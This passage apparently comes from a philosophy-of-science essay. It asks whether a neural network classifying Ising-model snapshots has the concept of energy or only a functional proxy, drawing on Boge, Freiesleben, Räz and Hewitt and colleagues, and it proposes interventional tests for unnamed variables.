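The same question arises for an Ising neuron that follows the energy closely but not perfectly. The neuron might be an imprecise signal for energy or an exact signal for something slightly different, such as the number of unlike pairs in part of the grid. Every neuron computes some function of the spins exactly, because its pre-activation is itself a function of the spins. Geiger and colleagues suggest that the less exact description can be the better explanation if it is simpler and predicts more.

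A network's mistakes can help to decide whether it has the concept of energy. Suppose a snapshot has an energy of −400, on the ordered side of the dividing value of about −370, but the classifier answers "disordered". A researcher then reads the energy signal in the second convolutional layer. If the signal is −340, the network has apparently misjudged the energy, and changing the signal to −400 should correct the answer. If the signal is already −400, the mistake arose later or came from another variable. Repeating this for many mistakes would show how often a wrong energy explains a wrong answer.

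The researcher would have to judge mistakes against the energy rather than the training label, because even a network that measured the energy perfectly would get about 5% of the labels wrong.

*Representation in large language models* (2025) argues against Harding's earlier version of the criterion that error must be possible, on the grounds that representation and misrepresentation alone do not explain success or failure. That is true, since a correct energy signal leads to a wrong answer if later layers process it incorrectly. But the proposed test does not rely on error alone, because it also checks whether correcting the signal corrects the answer.

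### A partial concept or a proxy

Suppose the classifier passes every test at J = 1 without a field and fails everywhere else. Freiesleben allows that people and networks can learn a concept to different degrees. His example is a child who can add positive numbers but makes mistakes when one of them is negative. The classifier could similarly have a concept of energy that works only for a single coupling.

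Boge (2024), in *Functional Concept Proxies and the Actually Smart Hans Problem*, would call this a "functional concept proxy" rather than a concept. He proposes the term for something that fills the same causal roles as a concept in one set of tasks but not in some task outside that set. The definition is deliberately broad. Boge says that an automatic door presumably has a proxy for "person", although its designers put it there, whereas neural networks can develop proxies themselves. The classifier's signal fits the definition well because it fills the role of energy in sorting snapshots with the usual coupling but not when the coupling changes.

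Boge gives two reasons for not attributing concepts to networks. One concerns consciousness. He relies more on the other, which is that concepts connect with one another and new connections can enrich them. He discusses a network that Chang and colleagues (2018) trained to classify simulated particle collisions. Its inputs did not include the mass of a short-lived particle, which physicists reconstruct from the particle's decay products. When the researchers reweighted the data so that this mass no longer carried any information, the network did no better than guessing in one of their two cases. Boge concludes that the network had a proxy for mass but not the concept, because the proxy had no links to "particle", "scatter" or "decay".

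Boge's evidence for the missing links is weaker than his evidence that the information mattered. He infers that the network would have failed on tasks that need those links, but nobody tested it on them. The experiment showed that the network's success depended on information about mass in the data, but it did not locate mass inside the network. Räz (2022), in *Emergence of Concepts in DNNs?*, is more optimistic about links. He finds evidence that networks can represent non-trivial inferential relations between concepts, although he considers our ability to identify the concepts themselves "severely limited".

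For the Ising classifier, however, Boge's conclusion is hard to avoid. The energy of a snapshot also determines how likely each spin is to flip and how much heat the magnet exchanges with its surroundings, and the classifier has no output for either. A network trained on several of these tasks would be a better candidate for having the concept, particularly if changing one internal signal changed its outputs for all of them consistently. Boge expects the case for attributing concepts to strengthen as systems take in more kinds of data.

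*Deep Neural Networks and Scientific Representation* (2026) argues that generic networks fall short of representing a physical system the way a scientific model does, but that an architecture based on theory could close the gap. An example would be an Ising network with a built-in step that multiplies neighbouring spins by J. Its energy signal would be easy to interpret, but the researcher would have supplied the concept.

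### Quantities without names

All four premises start from a quantity the researcher already has in mind. Freiesleben makes this point about a popular method that finds a concept's direction in a network by comparing examples of the concept with other examples. The method cannot find a concept that nobody can supply examples of. He speculates that there are probably many more useful concepts that humans do not use than ones they do.

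The Ising data may contain a case of this. When some simulations stop before reaching equilibrium, the best evidence about the phase is not the energy but the probability that a run of that length would produce the snapshot at a low temperature, divided by the probability at a high one. This ratio has a definite value for every snapshot, but physicists have no name or short formula for it. A network's approximation of the ratio would correlate strongly with energy, because the two indicate the same phase for most snapshots. A researcher who compared the network's neurons only with E, M and |M| would report that it had learned the energy.

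In *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025) argue that researchers should coin new words for such cases. Calling a network's signal "sentiment" or "energy" encourages people to assume that it matches the human concept, while a new label reminds them that it probably differs in ways they have yet to find. As evidence that people can learn a machine's concepts, they cite Schut and colleagues (2023), who extracted new chess concepts from the program AlphaZero and taught them to four top grandmasters.

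One reply is that existing language is enough, because a longer description can always replace a new word. Hewitt and colleagues grant that this may be possible but consider it too cumbersome to be useful. Physicists are better placed than most, because they can often write an unnamed quantity as a formula and calculate it for every snapshot. For example, the number of unlike pairs inside separate 2 by 2 blocks has no name but is easy to test.

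Boge is more worried about quantities that nobody thinks of writing down. Clever Hans was a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reading cues from its trainer. Boge uses "Actually Smart Hans" for the opposite case, a network that succeeds by using features that do generalise but for which people have no concept. He points out that the pendulum constants inside SciNet were easy to recognise because the researchers already knew which quantities to plot against its neurons.

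A researcher can look for an unnamed variable without guessing it first. For the Ising classifier, this would mean predicting the network's output as well as possible from E, M and |M|, then examining the part they don't predict. Among snapshots with the same energy and magnetisation, the researcher would compare those with the strongest "ordered" outputs to those with the strongest "disordered" outputs. If the first group consisted mostly of stripes, the missing variable would be easy to describe. If the two groups looked alike to a person but the difference persisted on new snapshots, the network would be using a variable that had not yet been named.
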